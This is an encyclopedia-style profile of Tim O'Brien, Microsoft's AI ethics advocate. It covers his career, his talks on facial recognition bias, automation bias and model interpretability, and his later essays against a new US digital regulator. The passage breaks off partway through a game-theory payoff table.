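# Tim O'Brien, Microsoft's General Manager of AI Programs: career, public role and later work

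## Career and appointment to Microsoft's AI ethics post

Tim O'Brien is a former Microsoft executive who held one of the first full-time corporate jobs in AI ethics. This work involves deciding how a company should build, sell and use artificial intelligence so that its systems do not discriminate, invade privacy or do other harm. Microsoft, like much of the industry, now calls it Responsible AI. O'Brien joined the company in 2003 and spent about a decade persuading software developers to build on its products. He then moved to corporate communications, and in May 2018 took a new post as General Manager, AI Programs.

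As General Manager of AI Programs, O'Brien explained and promoted ethical practice inside and outside Microsoft. He described the job as "advocacy and evangelism"; in the software industry, evangelism usually means winning people over to a technology. His title is misleading because it suggests that he ran AI products, which no public source shows.

Most of what outsiders know about the post comes from one article. Thomas Davenport interviewed O'Brien for *What does an AI ethicist do?*, which MIT Sloan Management Review published and the World Economic Forum reprinted in August 2019. Davenport called Microsoft and O'Brien "bellwethers" and noted that Salesforce and a few other vendors had since created similar positions. He also cited a 2018 Deloitte survey in which 32% of executives familiar with AI ranked its ethical risks among their top three AI concerns. The article is friendly and relies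 on O'Brien's own account, quoting no colleague, customer or critic on how well the job worked.

### Career up to 2017

The fullest chronology of O'Brien's career is a CV in European Forum Alpbach's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance*, the programme of a session on 23 August 2019 at an annual conference in the Austrian Alps. He has a bachelor's degree in engineering from Purdue University and an MBA from the Kellogg Graduate School of Management at Northwestern University. He was a senior consultant at Comdisco, a computer-leasing company, from 1995 to 1999, and director of marketing at the software firm Performant from 2000 to 2003. At Microsoft, he worked on platform strategy from 2003 to 2012, global communications from 2013 to 2017, and AI ethics from 2018. EqualAI, a non-profit concerned with bias in AI, introduced him on its podcast *In AI We Trust?* as a former engineer, marketer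 and consultant at start-ups and Fortune 500 companies. The CV lists no engineering job, so he presumably worked as an engineer before 1995.

A platform, in this sense, is the set of operating systems, tools and online services on which other companies' programmers build their own software. Its owner needs those programmers but cannot direct them, so it employs people to persuade them. In an interview that Microsoft (2007) published for its MIX web conference, O'Brien promoted Silverlight, a technology for interactive web pages, to marketing departments. He explained that companies attract customers, engage them and then excite them enough to recommend the product. Marketers had always had to choose between a personal approach and a large audience, he said, and software was easing that trade-off.

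A few years later, in a Network World interview from around 2010, O'Brien compared Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud computing services. Computerwoche reprinted the interview as *Microsoft Windows Azure and Amazon EC2 on collision course*. Amazon rented out bare virtual machines, which could run almost anything a customer had written, but the customer had to patch and maintain them. Azure handled that maintenance but made it harder to move existing programs across. O'Brien admitted this weakness and predicted that each company would move towards the other's model.

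*Where The Developers Are*, by James Governor, an analyst at RedMonk, which counts Microsoft among its clients, quotes O'Brien as saying that "one stack to run them all has gone away" and that Microsoft had to go where developers already were, such as the code-sharing site GitHub. In February 2014, the month Satya Nadella became chief executive, O'Brien cited as evidence in Computer Weekly's *Executive interview* Microsoft's 20,000 lines of driver code for Linux and 25,000 lines for a project to improve queries in Hadoop, the open-source data system. He was unimpressed by evangelism alone, saying that "the truth comes out with what you ship."

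These interviews do not quite match the CV, which lists him as a general manager from 2003. Davenport also gives him fifteen years at that rank. But Microsoft itself called him director of the Platform Strategy Group in 2007, and he was senior director around 2010. Governor's undated post and the 2014 interview do call him general manager. The CV probably applies his final rank to the whole period. The dates also differ slightly. In February 2014, a year after he moved to communications according to the CV, Computer Weekly still placed him in platform strategy, and he talked at length about developer tools. Either he changed jobs later than the CV indicates, or the magazine used an old title.

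He held the communications job by about 2015, when the marketing magazine Communicate interviewed him for *The evolution of Microsoft's brand strategy*. He said Microsoft's brand had become "terribly fragmented" and that people could love Xbox or Skype without knowing who made them. The company had begun to run advertisements that named no product. He also explained that Microsoft had dropped its old mission of a PC on every desktop because a mission, unlike a goal, should be something a company can never finish. When asked whether Microsoft was cool, he said that was for outsiders to decide.

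These interviews, none of which is about ethics or AI, show that O'Brien was a practised explainer, at ease with both engineers and marketing people. He brought that experience to the new post.

### Microsoft's AI ethics work before O'Brien

Microsoft had taken up AI ethics two years before O'Brien did. In 2016 it released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, and had to withdraw it after it soon began repeating their abuse. Nadella spoke about the ethics of AI at a developer conference that year. About three months after Tay's withdrawal, he published an article in *Slate* arguing that people and AI could live together well if AI was developed under strict safeguards. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* traces Microsoft's internal AI policies to that article.

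Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft Research Labs, and Brad Smith, the company's president and chief legal officer, then set up Aether, an internal advisory committee whose name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Davenport dates its founding to 2017. *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, gives 2016 and counts 2017 as the committee's first year, which probably explains the difference. Aether helped develop Microsoft's six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

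Aether also set up a review for what Microsoft called sensitive uses of AI. A product needed special scrutiny if its use or misuse was likely enough to seriously injure someone, physically or mentally; to affect a person's legal position or access to things like credit, work and housing; or to restrict someone's human rights. According to Horvitz's site, these reviews led the company to decline some customer engagements and limit others. In 2019 Aether helped form the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the review and sets and governs the company's rules, while Aether went back to giving advice.

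Smith spoke publicly for these efforts. In 2018 he announced in a blog post that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition software, which identifies or verifies a person from an image of the face, for uses that "encroach on democratic freedoms and human rights". In a 2020 Microsoft podcast he explained why he wanted a broader term than "ethics". Engineers were giving machines decision-making power that only people had held before, and he thought this also raised questions of law, human rights and responsibility to society.

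### How he got the job

O'Brien told Davenport that he had asked to make AI ethics his main work, inspired by the early steps of Microsoft's leaders. His interest grew out of his job running communications outside the United States, in which he travelled constantly and kept running into what he called the "geopolitics of technology". Customers were moving their data and computing to the cloud, where the firm that holds the data, the people it concerns and the machines that store it may all be in different countries. He thought technology, policy and geography were starting to collide, and that companies could not leave the ethical and policy issues to their lawyers.

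Microsoft had fought the US government in court over the privacy of customer data in its cloud, until new legislation made the dispute moot and the Supreme Court vacated the case. That dispute was about what the law required, while O'Brien's later work was closer to the question of what customers in Germany or China would think acceptable.

O'Brien had little formal training in ethics. When Davenport asked whether he had a degree in philosophy or theology, he said no. He had studied some ethics in his MBA's business law classes and had gone to a Jesuit high school. "Most of the ideas I talk about are not mine," he said, and he gave much of the credit to Smith. By August 2019, more than a year into the post, he had enrolled in the Master of Jurisprudence programme at the University of Washington School of Law, according to his European Forum Alpbach CV. The degree teaches law to people who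 do not intend to practise it.

O'Brien's thin preparation would have been a serious gap if Microsoft had mainly wanted him to judge hard cases. It matters less because most of his job was to present other people's ideas to a large audience.

### What the job involved

He started in May 2018 and was travelling almost immediately. He spoke at conferences, met Microsoft's customers, talked with analysts and researchers, coordinated work across the company and led a research project. A typical speech was his keynote to programmers on 11 June 2019, which Visual Studio Live!'s *Responsible Tech in the Era of AI* (2019) billed as a guide to the ethical side of facial recognition, chatbots and predictive analytics. Sources described his job in different ways. Visual Studio Live! called him General Manager, AI Programs, as did MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site, when it covered his session at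 Microsoft's Build conference that year. The Alpbach programme gave "General Manager AI Programs" above his entry and "General Manager, AI Ethics Advocacy and Evangelism" in the CV below, while EqualAI wrote that he "leads Ethical AI Advocacy".

O'Brien interpreted his role broadly. He told Davenport that AI was the "spark that lit ethics in tech", but he also spoke about data analytics, connected devices and virtual reality. He saw part of his job as spreading Smith's ideas more widely than Smith could alone while helping to run the company. He worked closely with Smith's legal team and had a "matrixed" reporting relationship to Horvitz, meaning one that cuts across the ordinary hierarchy. Davenport does not name O'Brien's main manager or mention any staff or budget. O'Brien may have had little of either, since he said that people at Microsoft could no longer expect a large budget and a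 big team at the outset, and instead got an idea moving and then tried to attract resources.

O'Brien was trying to get more people inside Microsoft to care about AI ethics, and he sent Davenport material to show that many already did. It included guidelines for building chatbots responsibly, work on health-care models that people can understand, and a "learning door" that recognised people entering and leaving Microsoft buildings if they had opted in. Davenport concluded that awareness of AI ethics was catching on "rapidly and broadly". The material is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, because O'Brien selected it and his job was to raise awareness. Davenport does not credit him with any of the projects.

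The sensitive-uses review could hold up a sale, but the profile does not describe O'Brien as having any say over products. He expected Microsoft to adopt more policies in time, on algorithmic bias, model transparency and particular applications such as predictive policing, where software forecasts crime for the police. He thought the unresolved questions were the most interesting part of the field, including what the law should do for people harmed by an AI system. Davenport wanted to learn what policies might come from O'Brien's work, but the only AI policy he could describe was Smith's, on facial recognition.

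An ethics evangelist depends on other people to build ethics into products, and O'Brien's 2014 remark about where the truth comes out applies here. Davenport seems to have recognized this difficulty, as he advised companies not to create such a role without strong support from senior executives. He believed Microsoft had that support.

### The study of how cultures differ

O'Brien's job included a research project to develop a global view of technology ethics, which grew out of what he had noticed on his travels. He suggested that people in Britain put up with video cameras on London's streets perhaps because they remembered IRA bombings, and that Germans guarded their privacy more closely because they had known the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. He thought the Chinese public tolerated facial recognition and social credit scores at least partly because social order is so important in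 Confucian moral philosophy. The project was to study such differences more deeply through ethnography, the close observation of how people behave, with advice from outside academics such as Erin Meyer of the business school INSEAD, who wrote *The Culture Map*. Davenport expected that publications might follow.

MobileSyrup reported from O'Brien's 2019 Build session that Microsoft was investing in cross-cultural research to avoid imposing Western values through its AI systems. No published study with O'Brien's name on it has turned up, but *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019) fits that description well. It reviews social science writing on the effects of AI and similar technologies in five regions, with a focus on fourteen countries. The team went through more than 800 articles and monographs in over a dozen languages during nine weeks between December 2018 and February 2019. Microsoft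 paid for the work, and the timing also fits.

However, the paper never mentions O'Brien. Its acknowledgments list sixteen researchers, and it cites other people at Microsoft, including Julie Brill, a deputy general counsel, on the difference between American talk of "privacy" and European talk of "data protection". The paper reviews existing literature and ends with a call for the kind of ethnography that Davenport described as part of the project. A connection is likely but unconfirmed, and the paper could be either the first stage of O'Brien's study or a separate commission.

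If the paper did come out of his project, it raised problems for some of his initial ideas. Hagerty and Rubinov warn against what the anthropologist Arthur Kleinman calls the "trait list approach", the habit of explaining what people do by the fixed beliefs of their culture. In a Californian medical case they retell, a doctor wanted to know which Mexican beliefs about health kept a father from bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic. An anthropologist found that the father drove a bus for low pay and could not afford to miss work.

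O'Brien's remark about Confucianism comes close to this kind of explanation, though he qualifies it with "at least in part." Hagerty and Rubinov agree with him that surveillance stirs little controversy in China and that the public there mostly approves of social credit. They explain this in more ordinary terms, saying that people accept surveillance in exchange for security and stability and believe the state is using social credit to prevent fraud. They also found no single national score in China, no facial recognition in the data behind the evaluations, and some signs that acceptance of surveillance was declining. O'Brien's German example holds up better, since they too name the Stasi among the things one has to know about to understand German culture.

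Their central finding, that words such as "fairness" and "privacy" mean different things in different societies, bears directly on Microsoft's AI principles. Even small differences in meaning can have real effects. In Brazilian Portuguese, Facebook's "like" button reads *curtir*, which is closer to "enjoy". When Indigenous land-rights activists in Brazil posted videos of violence against their communities and photographs of funerals, many users thought the posts were important but did not want to say they enjoyed them. Facebook's filtering algorithm treated the missing clicks as lack of interest and showed the posts to fewer people. Microsoft can expect similar problems because it states its ethics in half a dozen English terms and sells its products worldwide.

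Hagerty and Rubinov also concluded that AI tends to deepen existing inequality, and that low- and middle-income countries may be more exposed to its harms and less likely to share in its benefits. They found so little research on AI itself, anywhere in the world, that they relied on studies of mobile phones, social media and CCTV as proxies, so their conclusions are best read as forecasts.

The fieldwork they called for does not appear in the public record under O'Brien's name. Microsoft returned to the theme in a later post on AI around the world. Natasha Crampton, who heads the Office of Responsible AI, wrote there that earning people's trust means considering "the nuances of the countries and cultures" in which they use the technology, because "context matters".

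## Public talks and interviews, 2018 to 2020

O'Brien travelled often for his job, but few of his appearances are publicly documented. Besides Davenport's profile, there are records of a session at Microsoft's Build conference, an interview about facial recognition, a keynote to programmers, a panel in Austria and a podcast episode. All the appearances with a firm date took place in 2019. Journalists paraphrased his remarks at Build and in the interview. The only sources found for the keynote, the panel and the podcast are the organisers' announcements.

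### Microsoft Build, May 2019

At Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers, O'Brien gave a session in Seattle on the company's AI principles. MobileSyrup published the fullest account, which mixes his remarks with background added by the reporter. The reporter credits O'Brien by name with the main points on facial recognition, automation bias and accuracy, but does not make clear whether he told the article's other stories, such as a Hong Kong businessman's lawsuit over an AI-run hedge fund that allegedly lost him more than $20 million.

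On fairness, the reporter cited a New York Times article about an MIT researcher who had found that facial recognition software worked very well on white men and much worse on women and people of colour. One widely used set of training pictures was reportedly over 75% male and over 80% white. MobileSyrup described the errors as failures to identify people. Smith had written more precisely in a December 2018 Microsoft blog post, *Facial recognition*, that the errors arose when software tried to determine a person's gender, which is a different task from identifying the person.

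O'Brien added that facial recognition is likely to be overused on the populations for which it underperforms. If police scan members of one group three times as often as other people, and the software wrongly matches them twice as often per scan, that group will have six times as many false matches per person. A better algorithm would lower the error rate, but police would still scan the group more often.

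O'Brien warned about the safety risks of automation bias, people's tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. With a spell checker, the result might be a minor punctuation error. His more serious example was a drunk driver who passed out at the wheel of a Tesla in Palo Alto, California, in late 2018. The man had allegedly turned on Autopilot, the car's driver assistance system, to take him home. O'Brien thought the man felt he had permission to get behind the wheel because the car would do the driving.

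MobileSyrup wrongly said that Teslas were then capable of Level 3 automation, a claim the article does not attribute to O'Brien. Autopilot was a Level 2 system on the industry's 0-to-5 scale, meaning the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver takes over when prompted. MobileSyrup also expected Teslas with the "Full Self-Driving" package to reach Level 5, at which a car needs no driver anywhere, by the end of 2019, but they did not. The police tweet beside the story concerns a different drunk driver, whom officers found on the Bay Bridge in January 2018.

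The correction helps O'Brien's argument, since the driver had even less reason to trust the car than the article implied. But the example fits his definition only loosely, because the driver overestimated what the car could do rather than following a bad suggestion from it against better evidence. His mistake is closer to overreliance.

### The pneumonia model

O'Brien used a well-known medical case to show why people need to understand AI systems. In MobileSyrup's account, a hospital system that ranked pneumonia patients by severity rated those with asthma as low-risk. Asthmatics notice chest trouble early and doctors treat them first, so the data "didn't reflect people with asthma accurately". Doctors therefore chose a version of the system that was easier to understand.

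The case comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana worked at Microsoft Research, so O'Brien was drawing on a colleague's work. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks, whose many layers of calculation are hard for people to follow, were the most accurate. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each fact about the patient a single weight. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

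The researchers still judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression because of what they found in another model, which used readable if-then rules. One of its rules predicted that people with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But the researchers wanted to predict who needed a hospital bed in the first place. If doctors sent asthmatics home because of this rule, those patients would lose the intensive care that had lowered their risk of death.

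MobileSyrup was therefore wrong to blame inaccurate data. The data were correct about how asthmatics fared with intensive care, and the mistake would have been to use them to predict how asthmatics would fare without it. Caruana's slides *Transparent ML* (2017) support the article's remark about asthmatics noticing trouble early, listing earlier treatment as a further reason for the pattern.

Logistic regression, the readable model, had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could see this and fix it by changing one weight. The researchers knew ways to repair the neural network too, such as retraining it without asthmatics, but they worried about what else it might have learned. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home.

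The 2015 paper returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died, and 46 facts about each. Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, which works out a separate risk score for each fact and adds the scores up. They also allowed scores for a few pairs of facts:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *y* is whether the patient died, *x<sub>j</sub>* is one fact about the patient, such as age, and *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve the model learns from the data. Each *f<sub>ij</sub>* is a learned function of a pair of facts, β<sub>0</sub> is a constant, and *g* converts the probability of death to a scale on which scores can be added. A doctor can view every curve as a graph and delete or redraw one that makes no medical sense.

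This model found the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer than average, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care explained this too. The researchers had worried about what else the neural network had learned, and a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, notes that it had probably learned the chest pain pattern, though the rule-based system of the 1990s had not.

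Whether such a pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. According to *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under ordinary care, but it needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

### Are more accurate models harder to understand?

O'Brien told the Build audience that accuracy and understandability are inversely related. Linear regression, in MobileSyrup's example, is easy to explain, but deep neural networks are far more accurate. Many researchers thought the same, and Caruana and colleagues begin their abstract with a milder version of the claim. Their results point the other way. They also tested the methods on a larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days, and reported these AUC scores:

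| Method | Can people read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the one from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the best additive model. O'Brien's rule described the choice doctors faced in the 1990s, but by 2015 they no longer had to give up accuracy in this case.

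Six months before O'Brien's session, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had disputed the general rule that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, calling it a "myth" in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). When the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Rudin had helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to understand the models helped far more, because the team could find and correct mistakes in the data and false assumptions, then try again.

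Rudin's other main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, yet a model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts about as well. Rudin suspected that such tools stay in use partly because companies can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy, as they can for a secret formula.

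Rudin accepted that deep learning has a large lead in computer vision, which includes facial recognition. O'Brien's rule is a fair guide in that field, but a poor one for many decisions about medical care or bail, where people have the most reason to demand an explanation.

### What he said about Microsoft's conduct

O'Brien said at Build that Microsoft was not perfect and was still working out how to apply its principles. It decided whether to sell to a customer, including governments and armed forces, based on how the customer wanted to use the technology. Employees who were uncomfortable working for a particular customer could opt out of the project. Microsoft also wanted to help governments write rules for AI and was doing much of this work in US states, which he considered more agile than the federal government.

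The claim about customers has some support. A Californian law enforcement agency had asked for facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras so that they could check everyone they pulled over for a match among suspects. According to the Reuters report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*, Microsoft refused because it expected police to hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than other people. The request illustrates O'Brien's point about overuse, because a scan at every traffic stop would have multiplied the errors. Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts* reported that Microsoft had also rejected a deal with a country considered not free. Both stories rely on Microsoft's own account, which Smith gave in a talk at Stanford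 University in April 2019 without naming the agency.

In his December 2018 post, Smith had also promised to press for legislation in selected states and countries. The only evidence for the staff opt-out is O'Brien's own statement, and MobileSyrup gives no example of anyone using it. The reporter was not inclined to challenge him, and ended by calling Microsoft's stance "open, honest and impressive".

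### The facial recognition interview

O'Brien's most detailed comments on facial recognition appear in a Hungarian summary, *Az arcfelismerés kockázataitól tart a Microsoft* ("Microsoft fears the risks of facial recognition"), published by TMT, a journal for librarians and information specialists. TMT took the text from the Hungarian news site SG.hu and linked to an article on futurezone, an Austrian technology site. His remarks passed through at least two languages, so the summary does not preserve his exact words.

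The summary is undated, but it mentions a Californian ban on facial recognition by local authorities. California passed such a law in autumn 2019, so the interview probably appeared around then. O'Brien was in Austria that August, and futurezone may have met him there. TMT overstated the ban, which it also attributed to Oregon and New Hampshire. The laws in all three states concerned police body cameras, not every use of facial recognition by local authorities. TMT also called O'Brien Microsoft's head of ethics, a grander title than any Microsoft or its conference hosts gave him.

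O'Brien acknowledged that facial recognition has great benefits, such as identifying missing or dead people. He thought the biggest problem was the one he had raised at Build, that people trust automated tools and stop deciding for themselves, and that a wrong recommendation can seriously harm the person in front of the camera. Facial recognition illustrates automation bias better than the Tesla did, because an officer who arrests someone over a false match, despite an identity card showing another name, is trusting a machine over the evidence.

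He also objected to systems that infer a person's emotions from a single facial expression. Researchers often hired actors to pull various faces and used the expressions to train or adjust the software. But an actor's angry face shows what people do when asked to look angry. Real anger may look different or not show at all, and a person who scowls may just be concentrating.

O'Brien admitted that Microsoft's own software was biased. He said every company had a duty to disclose its systems' flaws and document them in plain language, because customers would not otherwise trust the technology. He considered mistakes acceptable if companies learned from them. He thought some bias would always remain, but that companies could reduce it and make facial recognition fairer.

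### Microsoft's policy and its critics

Much of this matched company policy. In his December 2018 post, Smith had urged governments to start regulating facial recognition in 2019, so that companies would not have to choose between social responsibility and market success. He wanted the law to make vendors explain in plain terms what their systems could and could not do, and to let independent testers check them for accuracy and bias. The law would also require qualified people to review the results before any decision that could injure someone or affect their rights. It would allow police to use the technology for ongoing surveillance of a particular person in public only with a court order or in an emergency that threatened death or serious injury. Smith also announced six principles for Microsoft's own work on facial recognition, separate from its six AI principles.

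O'Brien's duty to disclose flaws resembles Smith's proposal on documentation. But O'Brien's warning about misplaced trust points to a problem with Smith's proposal on human review. A reviewer who trusts the computer may simply approve its answer. Smith asked for "meaningful" review but did not explain how to stop reviewers from deferring to the computer.

Washington state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied within a week with *The best way to prevent a surveillance state* (2018). It agreed with Smith about the dangers but rejected his remedies. It accused him of assuming that the technology was bound to spread, when a democracy could decide not to have it. It argued that fixing biased software would not be enough, because police would still direct it at the communities they already watched too closely. It also found the rule on court orders too weak, because the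 rule covered only the tracking of specific individuals and would let a government scan whole crowds without suspicion. The ACLU wanted Microsoft to stop selling the technology to governments and to support a federal moratorium on government use.

The objection about crowds is a good one, because Smith warned in his post of a government that could follow "everyone everywhere", but the law he proposed restricted only the surveillance of particular people. The point about policing also limits how much O'Brien could hope to gain from fairer software, as his own remark about overuse implies.

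The two sides also disagreed about consent. Smith proposed that shops post a conspicuous notice, and that anyone who then walked in would have consented. The ACLU replied that people with little money or limited mobility may have only one grocery store within reach, so a notice gives them no choice. MobileSyrup's report on Build described two Canadian shopping malls that hid cameras in their directory kiosks to estimate visitors' age and gender. The reporter thought that avoiding the directory was hardly a fair way to opt out. Smith's rule would have exposed the cameras, if it covered software that estimates age without identifying anyone, but visitors who objected would still have had to stay away.

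Microsoft tightened its own rules for facial recognition in June 2022. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* (2022), Sarah Bird, a product manager, announced that new customers would have to apply for access and explain what they wanted it for. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval. Microsoft also withdrew features meant to infer emotion, gender, age and several other attributes from a face, but kept them for some accessibility tools, such as its Seeing AI app for blind people. Bird explained that researchers did not agree on what "emotions" are and that the link between expression and feeling varied by region, population and use.

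These reasons resemble O'Brien's doubts, and they show that Microsoft was still selling emotion recognition when he criticised it, so he was more candid in the interview than a spokesman usually is about his employer's products. His criticism did not necessarily lead to the 2022 decision. Bird credited researchers inside and outside the company and did not mention him, and Fortune (2022) reported that the change followed intense criticism of the technology, which companies had used to monitor job applicants during interviews.

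### Keynote, panel and podcast

O'Brien gave an hour-long keynote at the Visual Studio Live! conference in June 2019, open to programmers of every level. According to the announcement, it would cover ways to reduce bias in machine learning and to make neural networks "more explainable". Rudin's paper warns against relying on such explanations for important decisions. They usually come from a second, simpler model built to imitate the neural network. Rudin argued that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it matches the network 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which. It is unknown whether O'Brien discussed this problem.

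That August he joined a four-hour session on AI and governance at the European Forum Alpbach. The organisers asked what happens when governments base decisions on automated analysis, and how Europe might respond to the ethical problems. O'Brien was the only speaker from a technology company. The others included Sepp Hochreiter, who helped invent an influential type of neural network; Meredith Broussard, who wrote *Artificial Unintelligence*, a book about the limits of computers; and Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of self-driving cars.

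O'Brien appeared on an undated EqualAI podcast episode titled "Is there a role for me in building ethical AI?" According to its description, he explains what an AI ethicist does and how he and Microsoft came to the subject. He also discusses whether there is a role for "white guys" in the field, but the description doesn't include his answer.

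## Departure from Microsoft and later work

The podcast episode is the last public record of O'Brien at Microsoft. Its page is undated, but a podcast directory lists it among EqualAI's episodes for May 2021 and describes his work at Microsoft in the present tense. No source found gives the date of his departure or quotes him on his reasons for leaving.

### Is the later writer the same man?

In March 2022, less than a year after the podcast, a Tim O'Brien started a newsletter on technology policy. Tech Policy Press, an online journal, describes a contributor of that name as a "longtime tech industry veteran" who studies technology, policy, law and ethics, and lists him as an affiliate associate professor at the University of Washington's Evans School of Public Policy & Governance. An essay that ran in the journal on 22 August 2022 appeared in the newsletter a day later under the same title,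 so the contributor and the newsletter writer are the same person.

Neither publication connects him with Microsoft, so the match is based on the name, the university and the subject. The Microsoft executive was studying law at the University of Washington in 2019, according to his European Forum Alpbach CV, and had spent three years talking about the ethics and regulation of technology. Tim O'Brien is a common name, and the Seattle area has many technology veterans, so the match is probable but not certain. The rest of this section assumes they are the same person.

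The 2022 byline lists only the university post, which suggests he had left Microsoft by then. This is weak evidence, since universities usually give affiliate titles to people whose main job is elsewhere.

### The case against a new regulator

In *Do We Need a New Digital Regulatory Agency in the U.S.?*, O'Brien (2022) rejected the idea outright. It went back at least to 2016, when the researcher Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the agency that approves American medicines. Tutt's agency would sort algorithms into regulatory categories, keep harmful ones off the market, and have broad powers to demand disclosure and restrict use. O'Brien shared these aims, but he thought the real problem was that too few people in government understood technology. In his view, a new agency would not fix that, and the existing ones would have to spend more effort coordinating with it.

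His main example was a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, studied the road, the car, Uber's safety culture and the automated driving software. It found that the software could not correctly recognise a pedestrian outside a marked crosswalk, and it made recommendations to the agency that regulates car safety. O'Brien asked what a digital regulator would have added, and whether it would have led the software inquiry or helped with it.

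The example proves less than he wanted, because it shows that an existing agency can find a fault in software after someone has died. Tutt wanted to stop harmful software from being sold, which the board can't do since it only makes recommendations.

O'Brien's better argument was that there is no longer a separate "tech sector" to regulate. Amazon was in retail, logistics, health care, banking, film and home security, and each of those industries already had a regulator. Banks and other traditional businesses were also relying increasingly on algorithms. He considered this the larger problem, because the agencies that regulated those businesses often lacked the expertise even to frame the issues. A digital agency that took over regulating a bank's lending software would also have to learn banking.

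He wanted Congress to fund technical staff in each agency until everyone who worked there had a basic grasp of technology. In the meantime, he would accept half measures, such as a Bureau of Technology within the Federal Trade Commission, which a 2022 bill would have created, or committees of outside advisers. He noted that many such advisers work for companies the agencies regulate. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1974 until Congress defunded it in 1995. Without it, he expected lawmakers to fall further behind the agencies they are supposed to direct.

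The plan's weak point is hiring. Engineers who understand these systems are scarce and expensive, and dozens of agencies would compete for them, while a single agency could assign a few good ones to the hardest cases. O'Brien partly conceded this when he called a central bureau pragmatic in the near term.

The essay also put O'Brien at odds with Brad Smith, whose ideas it had once been his job to spread. Four months earlier, in April 2022, Smith had told a conference of privacy professionals that the time had come for a federal agency focused on digital platforms. He thought it illogical to ask legislatures to "go on a piecemeal basis and change each and every law separately", according to Brookings' *Time for a new digital regulatory authority*. O'Brien's essay does not mention Smith.

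In May 2023 Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which called for a new agency to license the most capable AI models. O'Brien's point about the vanishing tech sector is weaker against this narrower proposal, because only a few companies train such models and no existing regulator specializes in them. His worry about coordination still applies, since banking regulators would continue to oversee a bank that used a licensed model. Whether to create a new regulator was still an open question in March 2026, when *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) collected more than 20 studies, books, bills and other works that proposed or analysed a new digital regulator.

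### Self-regulation and the race between companies

O'Brien opposed a new agency, but he also criticised the industry. Between March 2022 and December 2024, he published a dozen essays with blunt titles and subtitles in *Tech & Policy*. "Policy Paradox" rejects the usual complaint that the law lags behind dubious technology, arguing instead that "policy is creating demand for it." An essay from June 2022, published three days after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, seems to offer an example, calling digital surveillance "tailor-made for a world of criminalized abortion". In other essays, he criticises the claim that anonymising data protects consumers and the habit of calling any simple program AI.

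"The charade of 'self-regulation'" (December 2023) compares companies' promises to police themselves to EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out interest, taxes and the declining value of assets. Its subtitle calls self-regulation "meaningless". Two weeks later, O'Brien wrote in an essay on police demands for Google's location data that only Congress could end the practice. These statements are much harsher than anything he is known to have said for Microsoft, though the company was already asking for laws on facial recognition when he spoke for it.

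The next essay, "Responsible AI and the Nash Equilibrium" (January 2024), has the subtitle "No one wants to go first." A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one per player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In symbols, for every player *i* and every other choice *s<sub>i</sub>* that player could make,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

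Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the player's payoff, the starred *s<sub>i</sub>* is the player's equilibrium choice, and *s<sub>−i</sub>* stands for everyone else's choices. An equilibrium can be bad for all concerned. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to test a new AI system thoroughly or release it at once. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B tests | B releases at once |
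|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
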